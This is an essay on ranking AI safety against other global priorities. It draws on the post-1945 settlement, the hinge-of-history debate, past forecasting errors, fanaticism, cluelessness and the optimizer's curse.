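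The polls offer some evidence against the objection that AI distracts from other problems. In Gallup's July poll, 6 percent of Americans named poverty, hunger or homelessness as the most important problem, 1 percent named the environment, and less than half a percent named technology, so technology can hardly have displaced either of the others for many people. In the Pew survey, AI came out slightly ahead of climate policy, by 44 to 41 percent, although respondents could rate both highly. The polls don't settle which problem is the most important, because Gallup asks about "today", so the answers probably reflect urgency more than scale, and voters have no special knowledge of what AI will do in 2040.

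### How the dangers affect one another

Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945. Eight decades later, the federation spent 18 months studying how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. According to the federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers.

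AI can make other problems better or worse. Software that reads satellite data in seconds might identify a false alarm of a nuclear attack, or it might raise one and leave a president less time to question it. A model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine might also help someone design a virus.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, call such effects existential risk factors, a term they borrow from Toby Ord. An existential risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, though it may not destroy humanity's future itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could push governments to use their worst weapons or develop new ones.

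AI rivalry could be another, even without superintelligence. If American and Chinese leaders each believe they must win a race, they have less reason to cooperate and more reason to skip safety precautions or build autonomous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think this could raise the chance of armed conflict and divert resources from other dangers. A war would make AI harder to govern, since armies would rush to deploy untested systems and the two governments would have trouble agreeing on any limits.

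They also treat AI's effects on surveillance, disinformation and the power of large companies as possible risk factors. Bender, Hanna and Gebru want regulators to deal with largely the same harms. If disinformation makes a country worse at handling a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, reducing it helps people now and also lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Because of these links, adding separate estimates for each problem can count the same risk twice. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 4 percent and the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 3 percent, and both figures include the same 1 percent chance that somebody uses AI to design a plague. Adding them gives 7 percent, but if the plague is their only overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4 + 3 − 1, or 6 percent.

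The ranking can then depend on how we classify the plague. If we count it under AI, AI leads by 4 percent to 2 percent, but if we count it under pandemics, the two are tied at 3 percent each.

Double counting also inflates the value of the work. Suppose filters on AI models would prevent half of these plagues, and stockpiled vaccines would stop half of any that occurred. Either programme alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but together they remove 0.75, not 1. The second programme a government funds therefore removes half as much of this risk as it would have alone. Other programmes strengthen each other. Inspectors can't check compliance with a treaty limiting AI until rival governments let them in, so inspection methods and diplomacy might each achieve little alone but a great deal together.

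The problems of the late 1940s were just as interconnected. British officials gave miners in the Ruhr extra food because trains and power stations needed their coal, and without trains food could not reach the cities. American officials feared that hunger would bring communists to power in France and Italy. Rivalry with Moscow helped the Marshall Plan through Congress, but it also made it harder to agree on controlling the atomic bomb. Some of the same wheat shipments helped feed Europe, restart its industry and keep France and Italy out of the Soviet camp, so adding up separate totals for these three goals would count those shipments three times.

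## Whether the present matters more than 1945

Officials in 1946 were dealing with emergencies such as wheat shortages, but some decisions from those years have lasted eight decades. The same five powers have permanent seats on the Security Council, and Korea is still divided into two hostile states, close to a line that two American officers picked in August 1945. Many people who put AI safety first think decisions about AI could last much longer, perhaps as long as civilisation does.

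If they are right, people alive now have a rare chance to influence the whole future and should use it. Otherwise, it may be better to save money for a later generation with more important choices to make. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such a period the "hinge of history". He thought we were living in it, and that humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, but he gave little argument for the claim.

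### How much good a dollar can do

William MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Hilary Greaves, found Parfit's claim unlikely in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He measures a time's influence by the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. He chose this measure because it bears on whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient donor should spend it today only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

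On this definition, influence depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might once have been able to change the course of history with no way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer couldn't have used the opportunity deliberately.

He then asks whether, if humanity has a vast future, we are among the most influential people who will ever live, say the top million. His first argument against this is that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of everyone who ever lives, which sets a very low base rate. If 100 trillion people are still to come, as in Greaves and MacAskill's modest future, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles other stars and a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a million trillion,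 about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill says a medical trial that barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. He doubts the arguments about AI and extinction are anywhere near that strong, because they are informal and mostly concern things that haven't happened.

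He also finds the conclusion suspicious. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it, although any other particular order was just as improbable. Suppose the prior chance that a person is among the most influential people is 1 in 100 million. If everyone who is among them realises it, and a bad argument convinces one in a hundred of the others that they are too, only about one in a million of the people who believe it would be right.

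MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge and will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and thought slavery and torture were normal. We would rather that person had left us money than tried to improve the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. If our descendants know that much more than we do, we should leave money to them.

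He grants that our time is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could destroy it. The population is also small compared with what it might become, so each person has a larger share of the world's resources, and anyone can contact almost anyone else instantly. He thinks the strongest reason is the speed of economic growth. If the economy grew 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast therefore can't last long, and this is the period when we are most likely to invent a technology that decides the future. *Most important century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, uses the same calculation to argue that the next few decades could be the most eventful of all.

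But rapid growth might last for centuries, so although it gives us reason to think that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, it doesn't show that they are alive today.

### The dispute over the starting point

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) argues that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis differs from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt, while MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

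This difference greatly changes the result. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the present generation are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1 × 1,000,000 ÷ 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion, even though the average future population across all the possibilities is still enormous. The chance that the present generation is the most influential from now on is at least 10 percent, because if it is the last, there are no later generations.

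Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, thinks that living so early in human history is a bigger coincidence than the one MacAskill points to, living at the most important time. If 100 trillion people will ever live, our being among the first 110 billion or so is already surprising. Yet we have to accept that we are, unless humanity's future is short or we are badly mistaken about our situation. About one in 13 of all people born so far is alive now, so it is only somewhat more surprising that we also live at the most important time. Early people could easily matter most, because they are few, they live on one planet, and they may invent weapons that could kill everyone before they invent reliable protection against them.

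Toby Ord reached a similar result in the comments on MacAskill's earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Extinction and permanent takeover can each happen only once, so the chance that a given century contains the decisive event should fall as we look further ahead. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that hasn't happened in n attempts has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000 for this century. But far more people are alive in a modern century than in an ancient one, and counting people instead of centuries raises the chance to about 1 in 20.

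MacAskill replied that, by the same rule, the first human should have been 50 percent confident of being the strongest person ever, even with billions of people to come. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones. That restriction seems right for extinction, although people might not be able to do much about the decisive event when it came.

The starting probability can therefore be 1 in 20 or less than 1 in 100 million, depending on assumptions that no experiment can test. In 2019, MacAskill ended up with a probability of 0.1 to 1 percent that this is the most influential century, and called the range "very made-up and very unstable". The base-rate argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that this century is the most influential, but it can't show that they are wrong.

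Mogensen notes a different weakness in MacAskill's argument from growing knowledge. It covers only how much good people could do by spending directly, while a donor has to choose between spending and investing. Suppose a unit of resources spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1600, 2 in 1945 and 4 today, and a unit invested did the same. Influence would have risen steadily, but that rise would give the donor no reason to prefer one over the other. MacAskill also doesn't clearly separate direct spending from investing. He counts time spent persuading others to become altruists as investment, but seems to count founding a religion as direct influence.

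### What people could change in 1945

1945 and the present probably belong to the same hinge on Parfit's definition, because his dangerous period lasts for centuries. His claim therefore doesn't rank one decade against another. MacAskill's definition allows that comparison, and his 2019 post lists World War II and the founding of the UN among the times that may have been especially influential. He adds that people at nearly all of those times knew too little to recognise or use their influence.

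Some people in 1946 were well aware of how important their work was. That February, about two dozen Americans on the occupation staff drafted a constitution for Japan in roughly a week. Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Tokyo, wrote the clauses on women's rights. The constitution took effect in 1947, and Japan had still not amended it 75 years later. Few people today could expect a week's work to affect so many lives for so long.

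In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explains why such openings tend to follow great wars, comparing the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 with the end of the Cold War. A great war discredits or destroys the old arrangements and leaves the winner with more power than it can expect to keep. The winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or give up some of its freedom in exchange for rules that will still serve it when it is weaker. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they are more willing to accept the rules if the winner is bound by them too. The United States, which made about half the world's manufactured goods in 1945, accepted such limits through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and later NATO.

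Talbert (2019), reviewing Ikenberry's *After Victory*, writes that winners paradoxically did best when they limited their own power. A winner's promise is hard to trust if the winner can easily break it, and Ikenberry thinks democracies make more credible promises because they decide in public and courts and elections restrain them. The historian Alex Roland (2003) wrote that Ikenberry seemed optimistic that the United States had found a workable formula and was using it to build "more and stickier institutions".

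A war makes such a settlement possible but does not guarantee it. In 1919 the American president helped design the League of Nations, but the Senate then rejected American membership. After 1945, the formula worked among the Western allies but produced no agreement with Moscow on the atomic bomb. Porter (2018) accepts that the post-war world was richer and more peaceful than the world before it, but calls the idea of a single liberal order "ahistorical". In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry considers how well his argument holds up after the Iraq War, the rise of China and the first Trump administration's attack on the post-war order.

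The division of Korea shows how a hurried decision can last much longer than intended. On the night of 10 August 1945, with Japan about to surrender and Soviet troops already entering Korea, two American colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, had about half an hour to propose a boundary between the occupying armies. They used a *National Geographic* map and chose the 38th parallel, which kept Seoul on the American side. Stalin accepted. The line was meant only to determine which army would accept the surrender of Japanese troops in each area, but by 1948 there were two Korean governments. The war that began in 1950 killed more than two million people and ended near the same line. By South Korean estimates, income per person is now more than twenty times higher in the South than in the North.

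In MacAskill's terms, that half-hour was pivotal but not very influential, because neither colonel could have known what the line would become. It also isn't clear what they should have done differently, since without an agreed line, Soviet troops might have occupied the whole peninsula before the Americans arrived.

For an ordinary donor, the opportunities of 1946 were good but probably no better than today's. A food parcel from the charity CARE cost $10, roughly $170 in today's money, and held about 40,000 calories. Eight parcels, for about $1,350, would have doubled a daily ration of 860 calories for a year. Even if one recipient in three would otherwise have died, which is surely too high, a donor would have paid about $4,000 to save a life, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bed nets.

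Some opportunities in politics or research may have been far better than that. But investing the money could still have been better than spending it in 1945. A dollar invested that year at 5 percent a year after inflation would now be worth about $52. If a dollar spent directly did ten times as much good in 1945 as it does today, 1945 was the more influential time, but an altruist who could reliably have passed the money on would still have done better to wait. Few people could have done that, since wars, taxes and careless heirs consume many fortunes within 80 years.

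### A century in a decade

Today there is no clear equivalent of 1945. No country has just won a great war, and the institutions founded then are still in place, including the veto in the UN Security Council. If governments build strong institutions only after disasters, the rules for AI may come late. But few existing rules for AI would obstruct new ones, so the first ones adopted may last.

The main argument that the present matters more than 1945 is based on the speed of technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that the world's research effort has been growing by less than 5 percent a year. Meanwhile, developers have been training leading AI models with about 4.5 times as much computing power each year, and they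 have also found methods that use it more effectively. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing the computing power used for training more than thirtyfold a year.

At first this hardly affects total research effort, because people still do most of the work. Once AI does as much research as humans, however, AI's growth drives the total. Suppose humans and AI each contribute one unit of research, and AI's contribution then grows tenfold in a year while the human contribution stays the same. The total rises from 2 units to 11. Human research growing at 5 percent a year would take decades to add that much.

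To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In their version, World War II lasts about seven months. The UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

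The same acceleration would have made the aftermath of World War II much harder to manage. The United States would have had five months, instead of about four years, between Hiroshima and the first Soviet atomic test. Congress took ten months to turn George Marshall's speech into law, and would have had one month to do it.

Faster technological progress is a problem because it is uneven. People don't think faster when machines do, and parliaments and courts keep to their timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but only if governments trusted them.

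Progress would be uneven too. AI might advance mathematics quickly, but a drug trial still takes years, and nobody can speed up an experiment on how childhood diet affects old age. Research also has diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument makes a period of very rapid change plausible if AI can replace human researchers, but whether a century of progress would happen in a decade depends on how severe these limits are.

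*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. Someone who sees history as a series of sudden accelerations will find a compressed century easier to believe than someone who thinks of how slowly factories adopted electricity. These views of history explain part of the disagreement, but whether AI can do a researcher's job is a factual question that people can test.

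### MacAskill's change of mind

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had moved away from his earlier scepticism. He used to give more weight to the "outside view", the assumption that the present is probably ordinary and that long trends will continue. He had since informally compared it with the "inside view", which involves trying to work out how a particular process operates. He thinks people using the inside view were right about the early spread of Covid-19, the timing of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, but says that superforecasters don't share many of his views.

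A few successful forecasts can't amount to a Bayes factor of 10 million. They also covered only months or years, whereas the claim that we are among the most influential people ever covers perhaps billions of years. By the standard MacAskill set in 2020, he should have changed his mind only a little. He changed it a lot, which suggests that either the standard was too strict or the old question was not the one that mattered. A donor choosing between spending now and saving for 2050 needs to know only whether the next decade offers better opportunities than later decades.

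He has a better argument on that narrower question. AI's share of the economy is growing from tiny to large, which can happen only once. Companies can increase their AI spending tenfold while it is small, but not once it is a large share of world output. Progress could therefore be unusually fast for a limited time.

Progress that fast would also change the argument from growing knowledge. If a century's worth of learning arrives by the late 2030s, the wiser people who should make our decisions may be us, only ten years older and with better advice. It would then make sense to wait on many questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that we could leave some problems to well-behaved superintelligent systems, but others will arrive before such systems do. Countries may also find it easier to agree to share power before they know who will win the race.

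If their argument is right, the next decade or two would probably be more influential than 1945, because people would make more lasting decisions in less time and with at least some warning. If AI develops more like electricity, the choices made between 1944 and 1947 may have mattered more. We can't yet tell which, but we can look at how well people judged such things in the past.

### The record of earlier judgements

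In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told the king of Qin that unifying the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill quotes this as an example of how easily people overrate their own time. Li Si exaggerated, but he was living through something important. The king unified China in 221 BC, and although his dynasty collapsed within 15 years, later rulers kept much of its system of government for two thousand years.

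Many thoughtful people in Britain in the 1930s considered preventing another war the top priority. More than 11 million people took part in the Peace Ballot of 1934 and 1935, an unofficial vote on disarmament and the League of Nations, and most backed both. They were right about the danger, but experts were often wrong about the form it would take. In 1937 British planners expected German bombing to kill 600,000 people within 60 days. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

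In 1933, hardly anyone was worrying about atomic weapons. That year, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard assigned a patent to the British navy to keep his idea secret. He had identified one of the greatest dangers of the century, but other scientists had little reason to believe him until the discovery of fission in 1938.

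In *80,000 Hours, If It Were Founded In Interwar Britain* (2022), the writer Ozy Brennan used a history of the period's fears to imagine the career advice they would have produced. The imaginary advisers rank ending war first, followed by eugenics, overthrowing capitalism and fighting political extremism, and they never mention atomic weapons. They put extremism last because they think a stronger League of Nations would take care of the Nazis, although they want other countries to take in refugees from Germany at once.

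Brennan invented the list, so it isn't evidence of how often people were wrong. But it makes it easy to imagine how intelligent, well-meaning people could choose an appalling priority, as the advisers do with their second.

People can misjudge a problem because they have the wrong values, as John Maynard Keynes did. Keynes, one of the main designers of the International Monetary Fund, was a director of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944, and in 1946 he called eugenics the most important branch of sociology. By then Nazi Germany had forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people and American states had sterilised tens of thousands, so better forecasting would not have corrected his view.

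After Hiroshima, many atomic scientists thought the most urgent task was to create a world government, or at least an international authority strong enough to control the bomb. In March 1946 Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer, Szilard and others published the essay collection *One World or None*, which sold more than 100,000 copies. By 1949 over a hundred members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution making a world federation a goal of American foreign policy. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1950 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism after a huge loss of life, or a single world government.

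None of these had happened by 2000. Russell and the scientists were wrong to think that only world government could prevent a catastrophe. But they didn't necessarily overestimate the danger, because the long peace may have been partly luck. Their warnings may also have helped, for example by making leaders more reluctant to use the bomb.

The fear of mass famine in the 1960s did more obvious harm. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. The next year, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed several million people, notably in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in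 1965 to 20 million in 1970, after farmers adopted varieties Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico.

Ehrlich's defenders can say that Borlaug averted the disaster, and they are partly right, because the food crisis of the mid-1960s pushed India to import the new seeds. But Borlaug had begun his work in 1944, and Ehrlich was still predicting catastrophe when harvests were already improving. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice, it might have caused part of the famine they predicted. Fear of overpopulation also encouraged India's government to sterilise more than six million men in 1976, many of them under pressure. The worst famine of the century had ended before these predictions, after killing tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961. Government policy was the main cause, and few people outside China knew how bad it was.

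### What the record supports

When a danger passes without a disaster, people can't easily tell whether someone averted it or it was never serious. In the years before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs may have worked, but some countries that had done much less also had few problems, so at least part of the spending was probably unnecessary.

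The ozone layer is a clearer case. Scientists could measure both the damage and the chemicals responsible, and after governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, the damage stopped getting worse. Because researchers understood the cause, we can be fairly confident that the agreement prevented serious harm.

The examples people remember are not a fair sample, either. People can cite Ehrlich to dismiss a warning or Szilard to defend one. MacAskill's 2019 post lists exaggerated fears about trains, bicycles and nuclear power, but he calls them "just anecdotes" and asks for a proper study of how often people overreact or underreact to new technology. Leaded petrol is an example of underreaction. Doctors warned in the 1920s that it would poison the public, and drivers went on using it for half a century. A fair study would have to include forgotten warnings and use criteria set in advance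 for judging which warnings were right.

Without that count, nobody can say what share of claims about the world's most important problem were correct. In the cases here, people who warned about war in the 1930s and atomic weapons in the 1940s had identified real dangers, but they were much less reliable about when disaster would come, how many it would kill and what would prevent it. Ehrlich was wrong even about whether the problem was getting better or worse. For AI, this is a reason to take the general warning seriously but put much less trust in any predicted date or single remedy. It is also a reason to prefer measures that would be useful even if the forecast were wrong, as better wheat was, to measures that would then be disastrous, as cutting off food aid would have been.

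## Why the ranking stays uncertain, and how people decide anyway

Few AI safety projects are as sure to be useful as developing better wheat was. A donor who can support only one cause has to rely on numbers nobody has measured, and a small change in one of them can reverse the ranking.

Suppose $1 billion of safety work will either cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points or achieve nothing. To match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000, the work would have to cut the risk by 0.0024 points on average. A donor who thinks it has a 1 percent chance of working expects an average cut of 0.001 points, which falls short. That would save 82,000 people now alive, at about $12,200 each. A donor who puts the chance at 5 percent expects an average cut of 0.005 points, which would save 410,000 people at about $2,440 each, twice as many as the charity would save.

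The two donors can agree about the size of the risk, the price of a bed net, whose lives count and everything else except the chance of success, and still reach different rankings. The ranking changes when that chance passes 2.4 percent, and no available evidence shows whether it is above or below that figure. Nobody has run a programme of this kind whose effect on extinction risk could be checked. Even 20 failed programmes would be weak evidence, because 20 failures in a row are only 2.3 times as likely with a 1 percent chance of success as with a 5 percent chance (0.99^20 ÷ 0.95^20).

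Someone who gives future people full weight can ignore this dispute. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, AI safety ranks above the health charity even if the work has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of succeeding. But the ranking then depends on a very small probability of a very large gain.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any sure but modest good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each seems worth taking.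 After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts every trade. A timid theory refuses one of them, so at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas set that option aside and find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe.

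One way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit, so that extra happy years eventually add almost nothing. But then the value of saving someone today can depend on how much good the universe already contains, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Another way is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. A choice affecting billions of people could then depend on whether the odds were just above or below that threshold.

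Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers such consequences worse than fanaticism itself. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. He admits that choosing the research feels absurd, but doubts that people's feelings about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it isn't evidence for fanaticism, because people who misjudge small probabilities could be giving them too much weight as easily as too little.

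There may also be a middle position. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion that a reasonable person may have no settled preference between the sure good and the long shot, and so isn't obliged to take either.

The case for AI safety doesn't require fanaticism if the risk is several percent and the work reduces it appreciably. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade. But a large risk is no reason to pay for work that can't reduce it, so funding should depend on the chance that the work changes the outcome. If the risk is 3 percent and a programme removes a tenth of it, the programme has about a 1 in 330 chance of preventing extinction. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely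 take precautions against one-in-a-million dangers. A 1 in 330 chance of saving everyone now alive can justify a large budget, even without counting trillions of descendants.

An individual's chance is far smaller. In the second donor's case, a $2,000 gift has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. But if 500,000 donors each refused because their own chance was so small, together they would turn down a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme first, and then ask whether one's own share is worth the money.

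So the objection is serious for someone who would fund AI safety at odds of 1 in 500,000 because the future might be vast. It has little force against someone who accepts the AI specialists' forecasts and has reason to think the work can reduce the risk by a tenth.

### Effects nobody can foresee

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a German priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Few good deeds turn out so badly, but almost anything we do affects which people are later born, and those effects continue for centuries. If they outweigh the effects we can predict, it is hard to see how we could know that any action does more good than another. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

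A common answer is that unknown good and bad effects are equally likely, so they cancel out on average. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted something like this for effects that are effectively random. She thought it failed where we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other. Bed nets, for example, save children, which may raise the future population, or lower it if parents who expect their children to survive decide to have fewer. A larger population might be good or bad for the world. Foreign charities might also weaken the local health services that people will need later.

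Mogensen thinks it can be reasonable to respond to such evidence with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. He then considers a decision rule called maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the range.

This rule would not settle the choice for the donor in the opening example if the $1 billion might also backfire, for instance by helping a company build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose the donor thinks the chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points is between 2 and 6 percent, and the chance of raising it by 0.1 points is between 1 and 4 percent. The expected cut is then between −0.002 and 0.005 points. That range includes the health charity's 0.0024, so the donor may choose either.

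The health charity has the same problem. Mogensen compares bed nets, which saved a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for each seriously ill child. He concludes that, on these assumptions, someone who cares only about the total good done need not prefer the nets. Most people will find that hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt either the rule or the idea that only the total good matters.

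In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues more broadly that to prefer one action for its total consequences, we need some reason to expect that a perfectly rational version of ourselves, able to add up all those consequences, would rate it higher. We have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. DiGiovanni thinks it always is, partly because we haven't yet thought of some of the outcomes that matter most, just as people in 1946 hadn't thought of nuclear winter. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he applied the argument to an AI safety project and found that it did good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

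The traditional reply is that a rational person assigns a probability to each possibility and calculates. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* quotes Greaves's description of this view and tries to apply it to bed nets, starting with the probability that a change in birth rates now will affect birth rates much later. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile beliefs, or best guesses that new information could easily overturn. In his view, a donor can act on a fragile guess but should also value research that might improve it. DiGiovanni objects that when the evidence permits many probabilities, choosing one is arbitrary.

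Philosophers have not settled this. An online competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays in August (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley, who wrote the cost-benefit chapter with Carl Shulman, won first prize. The judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because their minds had "not been significantly changed". This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

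Cluelessness about long-run effects weakens the argument that AI safety comes first because of its effects on all of future history, and it equally weakens the same argument for bed nets. An official sending wheat to the Ruhr in 1946 didn't need to know what Germany would be like in 2100, because her job was to feed people who were already hungry. DiGiovanni grants that people who set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably favour problems with nearer-term effects. Preventing a catastrophe in the next twenty years could be one of those problems, but only if safety work is more likely to prevent it than to bring it closer.

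### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even a donor who calculates the value of each option should be suspicious of the one that ranks highest. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated.

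The problem is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing between well-tested and speculative programmes. Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. The evaluator picked a speculative programme 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative ones. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that people make this mistake when they compare AI safety with giving cash to the poor.

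Smith and Winkler's correction moves each estimate towards the average for all options, and moves unreliable estimates furthest. The share of the gap that remains is

α = 1 / (1 + (error ÷ spread)²)

where "error" is the typical error in the estimate and "spread" is how much the options really differ. Suppose programmes save 100 lives per million dollars on average, with a spread of 50. Analysts estimate that a well-tested programme saves 200, with a typical error of 50, and that a speculative one saves 500, with a typical error of 200. For the well-tested programme α is 1/2, so the corrected estimate is 150. For the speculative one α is 1/17, and the estimate falls from 500 to about 124. The well-tested programme is now the better choice.

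If the programmes' true values differ much more, with a spread of 200, the corrected figures are about 194 and 300, and the speculative programme ranks first again. So someone who thinks the best causes are hundreds of times better than ordinary ones can believe a very high estimate for AI safety, but someone who thinks causes differ by a factor of five should not. Nobody has measured the spread, because that would require knowing the true value of many programmes like AI safety.

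Chris Smith, who has written about the optimiser's curse, suggests favouring options that look good under several different models. AI safety does fairly well by that standard. With the specialists' forecasts, it can come out ahead of bed nets both in a calculation that counts only people now alive and in a longtermist one. But both calculations use the same guess about how much the work reduces the risk, so if that guess is too high, both overestimate the value of the work.

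### When people disagree about what matters

In November 2025, staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, asked readers of an online forum which questions they would need answered before giving away an imaginary $20 million (Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*). One reader wanted research on the welfare of soil animals and microorganisms. He later wrote that he would rather warm slightly cold soil for enough nematodes than prevent a trillion years of human torture. Another reader replied that he wouldn't pay to prevent any number of pinpricks while people were being tortured. A third said he already knew exactly how he would spend the money.

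Better forecasts about AI would not resolve the disagreement between the first two readers. A person can also be unsure which of two moral views is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue for treating this kind of doubt much like doubt about facts, by weighting each view's recommendations by the probability that the view is correct.

One problem with weighing moral views by their probability is that views with enormous stakes tend to dominate. If someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that future people count fully and a 99 percent chance that they don't count at all, 100 trillion future lives still count as a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem goes deeper, because under the usual way of making these calculations, anyone who gives a reckless theory any probability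 at all has to act recklessly.

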